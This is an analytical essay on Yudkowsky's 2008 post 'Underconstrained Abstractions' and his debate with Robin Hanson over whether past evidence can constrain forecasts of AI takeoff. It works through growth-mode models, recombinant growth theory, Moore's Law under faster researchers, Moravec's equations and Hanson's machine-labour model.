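# "Underconstrained Abstractions": Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Hanson on how far past evidence can guide forecasts about AI

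## The 2008 debate and Hanson's rule for forecasting

"Underconstrained Abstractions" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published on 4 December 2008 during a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, which the debate called "foom". The post addresses a narrower question that kept getting in the way of the main one, which was how far past evidence can guide a forecast about something that has never happened. The day before, Hanson had proposed a rule that such forecasts should rest on ideas that have already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that several ideas can fit the same past data and still lead to different predictions. A theory is underconstrained when the available data fit its rivals equally well.

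The two men wrote on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality, and had been its main contributors since it began in November 2006. Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He had trained as a physicist, worked for nine years as a computer researcher and done early work on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Later that year the institute reprinted the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, dates the exchange from June to December 2008, though most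 of it falls in the last two months.

Hanson opened the November round with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve those same tools, keep the improvements to themselves, and then suddenly come to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and had a skilled team working on that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently.

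In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and thought it would more likely than not appear within a century. Both also thought long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, "but not strongly so". They differed modestly over the route. Hanson expected success to come first from copying scanned human brains into computers, perhaps in two to six decades, while Yudkowsky expected it from programmers writing an AI directly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Yudkowsky did not correct the higher figure in his comment on the post, where he objected only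 to being credited with an idea of the mathematician I. J. Good.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on so much that Hanson blamed the tenfold gap between them on their choice of abstractions. An abstraction is a description that keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, so that one can compare different things. Hanson took his from economists who study growth. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own, which few other analysts had adopted and which had no history of use on varied events.

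### The growth-mode forecast

Hanson's own abstraction was the growth mode, a long period in which the economy or population doubles at a steady rate, until a jump to a faster rate ends it. In the passage that Yudkowsky quoted in "The Weak Inside View", also on 18 November, Hanson counted perhaps four such jumps: the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He inferred from their statistics that another jump was perhaps overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century. The jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month.

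The numbers come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article Hanson wrote for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He estimated that the population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years. Farmers doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast again. If the next jump falls in the same range, growth will speed up by between 60 and 250 times. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a doubling time of about three weeks to three months, which is rather slower than the week to a month that Hanson gives. On when the next jump might come, he noted that the hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, and that the industrial era has lasted ten so far.

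Hanson's own forecast was radical, since an economy that doubles monthly would be stranger than anything in recorded history. He thought the most likely cause would be machines with human-level minds, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and machine workers could be produced far faster than human ones. In his account, the whole economy speeds up, with many machines and many owners. He found the story of a single machine taking over the world within a week interesting but unlikely any time soon.

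Hanson also hedged. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the two oldest transitions were very speculative, that economists did not know precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, and that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, though he thought ignoring the patterns was foolish too. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence simply stopped, Hanson gave a probability of roughly 1/4 to 1/2 that the series would not continue as it had, which he said would be only one or two bits of surprise. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and 1/4 gives two, the same as seeing two fair coins both land heads. Hanson was therefore offering the growth modes as a best guess, with up to even odds against them.

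### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky objected that the forecast didn't explain why these transitions occur or whether the same causes are still operating. He gave the example of house prices, which had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in the nature of real estate. He sorted forecasting problems into three kinds and put self-improving AI in the kind where a statistical record helps least.

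In some problems, people can predict each part precisely. Engineers could plot the course of the first Moon rocket, even though no such rocket had ever flown, because they knew how each component would behave. Yudkowsky used the term "strong inside view" for modeling the inside of a system in detail and calculating what it will do.

Other problems, such as writing a textbook, resemble many past ones, and people are habitually too optimistic about them. Textbook authors can imagine each chapter going well but not the particular delays they will face, so they do better to ask how long other textbooks took. This is called the outside view: forecasting from the results of similar past cases, known as the reference class, without modelling the new case in detail. Yudkowsky accepted the research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others showing that the outside view gives more accurate forecasts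 on problems of this sort.

Yudkowsky thought the outside view fails for things that are new because their underlying causes have changed, since people cannot agree on the reference class. His earlier dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*, illustrated this with Plato's argument that the dead must return to life, since waking follows sleep just as sleep follows waking. A sceptic asks why life should not be like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Both speakers can claim to be taking the outside view, and neither can show that his comparison is the right one. They can still use the weak inside view, which means reasoning about causes to reach loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where one conclusion has much more support than the others.

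Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given cost. Human engineers produce that trend, and their brains have run at the same speed throughout. If better-designed minds running a million times as fast took over the engineering, Yudkowsky thought that progress ought to speed up and that it would be a mistake to extend the old trend line through such a change. He would not predict whether the trend would stay exponential or what its new doubling time would be. More generally, he called a forecast "surface" when it carries a pattern across a change in the causes that produced the pattern. Extending Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015 is not surface in this sense, since much the same engineers would be doing the work.

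Yudkowsky's own character Plato best states the scheme's weakness. Any software manager whose project is late can claim that it is unlike all the others. And if two people find it easier to agree when they argue about inner causes, they may only be "coming to agreement on folly". Yudkowsky also could not point to a record of success. In "The Weak Inside View", he wondered how such loose causal reasoning had done historically when it conflicted with plain extrapolation, and admitted that he found it hard to think of a case.

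### The hammer

Hanson rejected the choice between surface and depth. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", on 19 November, he used the hammer, the oldest known tool, to show that what one needs to know about a thing depends on the question. Its length, head mass and recoil are enough to work out how hard it hits, while its volume and mass determine how much of a burden it is to carry in a tool kit. Someone who wants to hang it on a wall cares about texture and colour, and someone caught in a lightning storm should notice that it is long and conducts electricity. Each description leaves out nearly everything about the hammer but is right for its purpose. Likening a hammer to a mask because of their colours is therefore a shallow analogy if the question is about tool kits, but a deep analysis if it is about decoration.

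On this view, no feature is deep in itself, and an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits the job. Hanson held that the economics of innovation and growth supplied suitable abstractions for the arrival of machine minds, and that humans, farming and industry were relevantly alike in those terms. He kept to this position in a comment on Yudkowsky's later post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, where he agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and said that what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are.

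Yudkowsky replied the next day that the hammer examples had causal reasoning hidden in them. Volume and mass do not settle how awkward a thing is to carry. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but would be a great nuisance, as anyone can see by imagining it going into the kit. So people use a picture of causes to decide which features to keep, and Hanson's grouping of farming with AI must rest on such a picture too. This is a fair point about where abstractions come from, but it does not solve the problem Hanson's rule was meant to address, which is how to choose between two causal pictures when each seems natural to the people who hold it.

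### "Test Near, Apply Far"

Hanson stated the rule on 3 December in a short post called "Test Near, Apply Far", which does not mention AI. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He told them that the markets could, but that any doubts about them should be tested on other topics.

Hanson began from the premise that it is "way too easy" to come up with new mechanisms, theories and abstractions, and that there are endless ways to divide up the world. It therefore counts for very little that someone has thought of an abstraction, or that it seems to make sense of a distant subject. An abstraction has to give useful insight that other abstractions do not easily give.

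To find out whether it does, people have to vet it, Hanson's word for testing an abstraction on well-known cases and against its rivals before relying on it. They can do this only where they already know a lot. For prediction markets, that means topics with many similar forecasts over a short time and other forecasting methods to compare them with. A theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps is hard to check on Newton and Einstein, because there are few people like them and we know little about those few, so people should check whether it also explains ordinary insights. Likewise, an astronomer who proposes that a new kind of matter fills the voids of the distant universe should ask where one could find or make some of it nearby.

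Hanson concludes that forecasters should not try out new ideas on distant subjects, where they have little choice but to use what has worked on familiar ones. In the AI debate, this favours growth economics, which Hanson had told Yudkowsky in November had been tried out by thousands of researchers over decades. It counts against Yudkowsky's theory of optimization, which he had developed largely on his own.

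The argument is strongest as a warning about ideas that are easy to invent. It is less clear why a tool that works on familiar cases should also work on a distant one, and the post offers little support for this beyond the lack of anything better. Hanson's rule ranks the tools a forecaster has, but even the best of them may be poor. A rule of thumb can work on every familiar case because they all share some condition, and fail when that condition no longer holds. Yudkowsky had this worry about Moore's Law.

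Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on this in the comments, asking how he would have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that could have been tested before it happened. He called this a way of testing Hanson's "abstraction about abstractions", and also asked whether anyone could have foreseen the recent upheaval in the financial markets by following Hanson's advice. Hanson answered only the question about human intelligence. He replied that it was very hard to say what evidence would have been readily available to imaginary observers who knew the Earth's history up to that point, and that some of them might well not have had enough to make a decent forecast.

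That is a real concession, since it allows that the rule can leave a forecaster unable to predict the largest events, and both men thought AI would be one of them. But the objection succeeds only if some other method would have done better, and Yudkowsky had been careful not to claim one. Two weeks earlier, in "The First World Takeover", he had described the first molecule that copied itself as a break in history that no extrapolation could have predicted, and had added that he was not claiming he would have guessed what came of it.

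Yudkowsky did suggest a way to forecast something new. In a comment on the hammer post, he pointed out that the atoms in the first living things behaved like all other atoms, and that only their arrangement was new. An observer could have reasoned from the familiar parts to the unfamiliar whole. This does not obviously break Hanson's rule, because knowledge of the parts comes from nearby cases, as the rule requires. It breaks the rule only if the theory of how the parts act together must also have been shown to work somewhere else first, which may be impossible for the first thing of its kind.

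## Why past evidence can support several theories at once

Yudkowsky's post opens by quoting Hanson's rule. He wrote that he too preferred concepts he could check against history, but he regarded this as one of several methods for dealing with a future that is hard to predict. He argued that several abstractions may fit the same history, so a good fit does not show that any one of them is right. He added that even people who agree on an abstraction may have more than one way to apply it to the future.

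Yudkowsky first used his own argument as an example. He had offered many separate reasons why an AI's growth might suddenly steepen, not all of which had to be true. He could instead have relied only on the sharp rise in ability that came with human intelligence. That story would have been simpler, and it would have sounded like verified fact because human evolution has already happened. But other stories might fit the same history. Yudkowsky thought this problem was worse for the end products of many moving parts than for highly regular things like atoms. He added that if only one story obviously fit the data, nobody would bother with another.

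Underconstraint differs from overfitting, which is a fault in a single model. A model overfits when it has so many adjustable numbers that it could have matched almost any data. A curve with ten free parameters can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. A statistician can often detect overfitting by fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Theories are underconstrained when several of them fit the same data, and each may be very simple. Two theories with one adjustable number each can agree on every observation so far and differ only in what they predict under new conditions. Both will pass the statistician's test if the held-back data come from the same conditions as the rest.

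### Combining ideas

The post's example from economics grew out of a mistake Yudkowsky made in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from November 2008. He wrote there that economists did not seem to ask where discoveries come from, and he invited correction. Hanson and another commenter pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which models technical progress as a result of activity inside the economy instead of assuming it. Yudkowsky retracted the remark and started reading. He did not name the "seminal literature" that he then criticised, but it is almost certainly Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which Hanson had particularly recommended.

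In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from recombining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, recounts Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Yudkowsky described a version in which researchers combine ideas three at a time, so that *N* ideas give

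*N*! / (3! (*N* − 3)!)

possible combinations. Ten ideas give 120 and a hundred give 161,700. Researchers soon have far more combinations than they can try, and the pace of progress then depends on how many they can explore.

Yudkowsky allowed that such a theory might fit the economic record. But he objected that the record can support only the part of the theory that explains it, namely that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other formula that makes ideas plentiful would fit equally well.

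The mathematics of the model supports Yudkowsky's point. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out the model for combinations of any size. Let *H* be the number of new combinations in a period and *R* the total spending on research. Each combination receives *R*/*H*, and its chance of becoming a useful idea is π(*R*/*H*), which rises with spending. The number of useful new ideas is therefore *H* × π(*R*/*H*). When *H* is very large, each combination receives very little, and for small sums the chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, or *c* × *R*/*H* for some constant *c*. Multiplying by *H* gives *c* × *R*. In the long run, then, the supply of useful ideas depends on research spending, not on whether researchers combine ideas in pairs or in threes. For example, a laboratory that can test only fifty combinations a year will test fifty, whether it has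 4,950 pairs or 161,700 triples to choose from, the numbers that a hundred ideas produce.

Weitzman acknowledged this in his paper's abstract, which says its main theme is that growth is limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to process them. One can also defend the formula as a reason why ideas should be plentiful, whereas Yudkowsky would have economists simply assume that they are. But a record of steady growth cannot distinguish that reason from others, and nobody had run an experiment to watch ideas recombine. Yudkowsky's sharper complaint was that the formula doesn't affect the forecast either. It would begin to matter if research became so cheap that explorers were no longer scarce, which has not yet happened in any economy.

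He also doubted that the model fit the data at all. His friends in venture capital would have laughed at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas. He suggested that the quality of ideas might follow a bell curve or a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) supplies such a distribution. Jones agrees that the combinations play "essentially no formal role" in Weitzman's growth rate, and finds this disappointing. In Jones's model each combination, or recipe, has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best one found so far. Most recipes are useless, like chicken ice cream, an example reportedly from the economist George Akerlof. Researchers who have worked through every combination of *N* ingredients have tried 2^*N* recipes. If quality follows a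 bell curve, the best recipe improves roughly as the square root of *N*, so when *N* grows exponentially, productivity also grows exponentially, at half the rate. Yudkowsky's complaint was fair to Weitzman but not to the field as a whole, because Kortum had already built a growth model on a power law in 1997.

Jones's results also give a clearer example of underconstraint than the one in the post. If *N* grows by 4% a year and quality follows a bell curve, productivity grows by 2%. It also grows by 2% if *N* grows by 2% and quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat fatter tail. Kortum's power law also produces steady growth, with the number of ideas tried growing much more slowly. Steady growth rules out some distributions, which would make growth speed up or become linear, but we can't tell from it which of the others is correct.

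Jones used other data to try to distinguish the two models. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each a large improvement, and US inventors did receive around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones's model implies a growing flow of small improvements. The US Patent Office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors, and between 1950 and 1990 patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. Jones admits that legal reforms may have changed what a patent means and that no measure of innovation is very good. Still, theories that fit one set of data equally well may not fit another equally well.

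Jones also assumes that the quality of each recipe is independent of all the others, even when two recipes share nearly every ingredient. The patent counts do not test this assumption. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky had defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Such insights would link the quality of many recipes, and Jones leaves that kind of correlation for later work.

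### What Moore's Law measures

Several theories fit the record of Moore's Law equally well but lead to very different forecasts. Computing power may simply double with calendar time. It may instead depend on investment in factories and research, which could have grown even faster. If spending had quadrupled each time computing power doubled, for example, computing power would have grown as the square root of investment, and the trend would end if investment levelled off. Or computing power may depend on how much thinking researchers do, which has tracked calendar time because human brains run at a constant speed.

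Yudkowsky thought the calendar reading was silly. He asked whether history would have kept to the same timetable if the researchers of the last fifty years had been running on the latest computer chips. The next day, in "Sustained Strong Recursion", he worked out what would happen if researchers were uploads (human minds running as software) on the chips they were designing.

Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the research time that these people have lived through, and *s* the speed of the chips. On the calendar reading *s* = e^*t*, in units chosen to remove the constants, and on the research reading *s* = e^*y*. For human researchers a calendar year is also a year of research, so *y* = *t* and the two formulas are identical. Measurements of past chips cannot tell them apart. But uploads on chips of speed *s* live through *s* years of research in each calendar year, so that

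d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*.

Rearranging gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−*y*) = *t* − *C*, where the starting point fixes the constant *C*, and therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

As *t* approaches *C*, both *y* and chip speed go to infinity. On the calendar reading, chip speed continues along the same exponential.

Yudkowsky also put this in terms of doublings. If chips double in speed every 18 months of research, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months. Researchers who now think twice as fast finish the next one in 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The periods add up to 36 months. The equation gives a shorter total, 18/ln 2 or about 26 months, because it assumes that researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, without waiting for a full doubling. They therefore speed up during the first doubling and finish it in 13 months.

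| Doublings completed | Calendar reading | Research reading, upgrade after each doubling | Research reading, continuous upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months | 13.0 months |
| 2 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 3 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 4 | 72 months | 33.8 months | 24.3 months |
| No limit | never | 36 months | 26.0 months |

At 26 months, when the equation reaches infinity, the calendar reading has chips only 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

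Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offered it to illustrate how a growth curve changes shape when a process's output keeps making the process faster. Known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, so the chips would eventually reach physical limits and the growth would stop. If Moore's Law were going to stall for ten years of research, the uploads would still have to live through those ten years, though at 64 times human speed this would take less than two calendar months. The scenario also covers only faster minds, while Yudkowsky thought smarter ones were the interesting part of the problem.

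Yudkowsky distinguished this from the ordinary use of computers as tools. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to perhaps 19 if Intel's engineers had to work on computers ten years out of date, and fall to perhaps 17 if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future. He had no inside knowledge of Intel and said he was ready to be corrected.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that direct measurements could not decide between the calendar and research readings, and he preferred the research reading because of what people already know about causes. That seems right, since the passage of time does not itself design chips. But rejecting the calendar reading does not rule out the investment reading, because fast minds would still need someone to build factories and run experiments. "Sustained Strong Recursion" avoids this difficulty by assuming that robots, customers and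 investors all speed up along with the researchers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the same model nine years earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) makes computer speed an exponential function of the world's knowledge. At first, human effort adds to knowledge at a steady rate, which gives the ordinary Moore's Law. Computers then take over and add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) examines the more general equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*, starting from *x* = 1. When *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and *x* never reaches infinity. When *p* is 2, *x* reaches infinity at *t* = 1, and when *p* is 1.1, it does so at *t* = 10.

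Moravec's exponent *p* is 1 for chip speed under the calendar reading and 2 under Yudkowsky's research reading. Values in between describe researchers who benefit somewhat from thinking faster but spend part of their time waiting for other things. At *p* = 1.1, the 26 months become almost 22 years. The history of chips cannot determine *p*, because every researcher in that history thought at human speed.

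People had raised the same problem with Moravec's equations. In a 1999 mailing-list thread, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, given diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers and people. Someone else in the thread complained that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Hanson responded similarly to Yudkowsky in 2008, calling the model "extremely stark" and saying it left out the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models.

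### One trend, several dates

Yudkowsky used Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* to show that agreeing on an abstraction may not settle the forecast. Moravec had argued at length about how much computing power the human brain uses, but much less about whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether to expect AI as soon as a supercomputer had that much. Yudkowsky added that, by Moravec's calculations, AI should have arrived by about 2008.

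That date is doubtful. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he estimated a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the retina's edge and motion detection. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain, then extrapolated the falling cost of computing to find when a $10,000 machine would reach that speed. The result was about 2020 or 2030, so this forecast could not have failed by 2008. *Mind Children* also predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the same power before 2010, and Yudkowsky probably had that prediction in mind.

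By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations per second. In 2004, Virginia Tech passed that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. But Moravec did not expect anyone to use such machines for AI. In a 1998 article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he asked why anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of real humans were cheaply available.

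Yudkowsky's example works better with the dates corrected. Two forecasters can accept Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and his cost trend, yet predict dates for AI that are decades apart because they disagree about how cheap a computer must be before people build an AI on it. In 1974 Moravec charted the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold each decade. At that rate, the computing power of a $10 million machine would take twenty years to fall in price to $1,000.

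Moravec's own dates changed largely for this reason. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he no longer expected an AI Apollo project, and thought spending like that of the weapons laboratories might provide it in about twenty. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he waited for cheap machines. His estimate of the power needed had meanwhile risen tenfold, but on his chart that increase accounts for only about five years of the change.

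Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Anyone who agreed with McCarthy could accept every point on Moravec's cost curve without using it to predict when AI would arrive.

### What a forecaster may conclude

None of this makes a fast takeoff more likely than a slow one. Suppose that theories A and B gave the same probability to everything that people have observed, which we can call *D*. By Bayes' rule,

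P(A|*D*) / P(B|*D*) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(*D*|A) / P(*D*|B)].

The last ratio is 1, so the evidence leaves the odds between the two theories unchanged. Someone who had other grounds for thinking A a hundred times less likely than B should still think so. This may help to explain the tenfold gap between Hanson and Yudkowsky over foom, since both knew the same history and it gives neither a reason to move towards the other's view.

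A forecaster who relies on one theory because it fits the past should become less confident in it and give some belief to the rivals that fit as well. How much belief each rival deserves depends on arguments other than its fit with the past. Yudkowsky needs such an argument for his research reading of Moore's Law as much as Hanson needs one for his growth modes.

Hanson's rule can also handle some underconstraint. Vetting already covers rival abstractions, and the usual way to choose between them is to look at more varied cases, as Jones did with patents. To test whether Moore's Law depends on the calendar or on investment, one could look for industries or periods in which spending rose at different rates. But researchers' thinking speed has never varied much, so there is no nearby case to show what happens when it does. Yudkowsky ends the post by asking what other methods a forecaster could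 use, and leaves the question open.

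## Whether Yudkowsky's own theories were better supported

About two weeks before the post, Hanson had asked Yudkowsky for evidence. Yudkowsky viewed natural selection and human thought as processes that search for better designs, and he paid special attention to rare changes that improve the search itself, such as sexual reproduction. Hanson took this theory to imply that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells and sex in biology and with writing and science in human history. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky praised the attempt but doubted that anyone could test his theory so directly. Historical records mostly count bodies or goods, while he wanted to know how fast useful information builds up. For example, wolves that burn 10% more energy to hunt 20% better may drive out their rivals and still leave fewer wolves overall,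 because prey is limited.

Yudkowsky admitted that his theories "have lots of parameters". In his next post, "Life's Story Continues", he named three quantities: how good the nearby improvements are, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the search uses them. He guessed, without working out the mathematics, that the speed of a certain kind of evolution grows only with the logarithm of population, so a million animals would evolve only twice as fast as a thousand. He joked that his abstractions were already breaking down when he came to DNA, which blurred his distinction between better designs and better searching.

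Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky's theories did not connect to history, he hoped they connected to some other data. Yudkowsky answered that how closely a theory must fit data depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting the doubling time of the next growth curve requires a close fit. Predicting that nobody will find rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period requires much less, and he thought the question of whether AI could take off smoothly was of this easier kind.

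The defence works for the rabbits because evolution rules them out whatever the values of its parameters. For AI, it works only if most plausible values of Yudkowsky's parameters lead to a sharp takeoff. He believed they do, and that a smooth takeoff needs values in a narrow range, but he had not measured any of the parameters.

### Brain size

In a comment on "Underconstrained Abstractions", Hanson first asked what he should conclude from the flaws of one economic model, and whether Yudkowsky meant that the field was useless as a source of abstractions or just that Yudkowsky's own were as good. Yudkowsky replied that the model was only an example and might turn out to be a fine theory. But he said that anyone who criticises other people's abstractions should also ask how tightly the data constrain their own, and he invited Hanson to ask this about Yudkowsky's.

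Hanson also questioned Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection did not run into diminishing returns on brain size or genetic complexity. He asked whether this came from existing research or was a new result that journals might want to publish. Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had studied it, but he argued that the human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and has mostly the same architecture. He added that brain-related genes had been under stronger selection in the human line, but not a thousand times stronger. He thought this was enough to make his point.

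Hanson called the factor of four "far from sufficient" and did not elaborate. Returns diminish when each step brings less than the one before, but a comparison of two species covers only one step. If ability grows as the square root of brain size, which is a steeply diminishing return, a brain four times as large is twice as able. If ability grows as the square of brain size, it is sixteen times as able. Choosing between these would require measuring whether a human is two or sixteen times as able as a chimpanzee, and nobody has a unit for that. Human technology is not a suitable measure, because elephants have larger brains than humans but no technology, and because human technology draws on knowledge that people have shared and stored over many generations.

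Yudkowsky's later post "True Sources of Disagreement" further weakens the inference by pointing out that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee could have produced a technological civilization, people would be having the debate at that lower level of intelligence. Humans may therefore be only just past a threshold. That would explain why a modest change in the brain had enormous effects, but it gives no reason to expect as much from the next fourfold increase. The comparison does show that evolution could reach human intelligence without a vastly larger brain, but a sharp takeoff also requires returns to stay high beyond the human level.

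Hanson then repeated his earlier charge that Yudkowsky mainly asked people to believe "new unvetted theories and abstractions". He added that Yudkowsky kept writing "verify", a very high standard, when Hanson had only asked people to vet and validate.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Moore's Law would have continued as it did if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He also asked which abstractions Hanson would use to decide, and whether hundreds of researchers had vetted them.

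### Hanson's model of machine workers

Hanson referred him to a paper that he had first announced by email as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the later version, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ.

Here *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents show how much output responds to each input, so if α is 0.25, 1% more labour produces about 0.25% more output. Hanson's new step was to write *L* = *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace it.

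At first such machines cost too much for anyone to build. Let *a* be the growth rate of technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. If interest rates stay constant, output grows at the rate

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines are cheap enough to do human jobs, investors can produce as much labour as they want at computer prices. Human population growth then drops out of the formula and labour's exponent joins that of computers:

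*g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. Under the first formula, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Under the second, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Wages rise while computers help people do their jobs, and can later fall as fast as computer prices. These growth rates are sensitive to the inputs. When Hanson raised the exponents by a fifth and adjusted technology growth to keep the same starting point, the 18-month doubling time fell to less than six months.

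Yudkowsky objected that the paper took Moore's Law as given and never mentioned minds faster than human ones. He was right about the version behind the 45% figure, in which computer prices halve every two years no matter who designs the computers. This is the calendar reading of Moore's Law again. But he overlooked, or gave no weight to, a short variant in which technology improves with experience of production, which economists call learning by doing. Hanson chose its settings to reproduce the same 16-year doubling time, then let machines take over a little of labour's role. Two figures in the table were calculated from his formulas, one for the main version at 0.24 and one for learning by doing at 0.

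| Exponent on human labour | Doubling time if technology improves on a fixed schedule | Doubling time if technology improves with experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 14 years | none: growth keeps accelerating |
| 0 | 18 months | none: growth keeps accelerating |

Hanson's paper is therefore a good example of underconstraint. Both versions of his model match past growth, but changing one exponent by one hundredth makes their forecasts completely different. He kept to the fixed schedule of computer improvement so that nobody could attribute his dramatic results to a peculiar model. That was a sensible way to persuade economists, but it is no evidence that computers will improve on schedule when they do the work of improvement themselves. The accelerating version does not vindicate Yudkowsky either, since it describes a whole economy,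 not one AI leaving everyone else behind.

Hanson supported the 45% figure with a separate projection from the history of growth. Its median date for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years was around 2025. That has not happened, but a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, and Hanson had warned of large uncertainties, so the miss counts only mildly against him.

### Whether faster minds are just more labour

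Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson would call it unvetted. He wanted the criterion stated "aloud for all to hear", since a rule against easily invented ideas must apply to everyone's. Hanson replied that economists' simplest models have a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. A model that includes only speed treats the rest as constant.

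Yudkowsky thought this missed the main effect. Nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and software managers know that adding people does not shorten a project in proportion. Likewise, ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot match a hundred working for a hundred years, because good ideas build on earlier ones. He also gave a lower limit on the benefit of faster chips. Someone with chips a hundred times as fast can run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, run a hundred times as many, or choose a mixture, and the best of these options must be at least as good as the first.

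Hanson allowed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately, but noted that companies such as Intel trade off workers' hours against their pay and experience, so they care about more than speed. Yudkowsky's lower limit also applies only to the thinking. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, researchers who think a hundred times as fast finish it about nine times as fast.

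In "True Sources of Disagreement", on 8 December, Yudkowsky compared Hanson's paper with his own equation for researchers running on the chips they design. He thought past experience constrained Hanson's model at most as much as his own, which was simpler and introduced fewer new quantities. Hanson answered that most readers could not judge this, but specialists in growth models could. They discussed asking one of Hanson's colleagues, an economist who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was willing but said he would not necessarily trust such experts, whose experience was entirely with humans. Economists and technologists have not settled the matter since. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes them as far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

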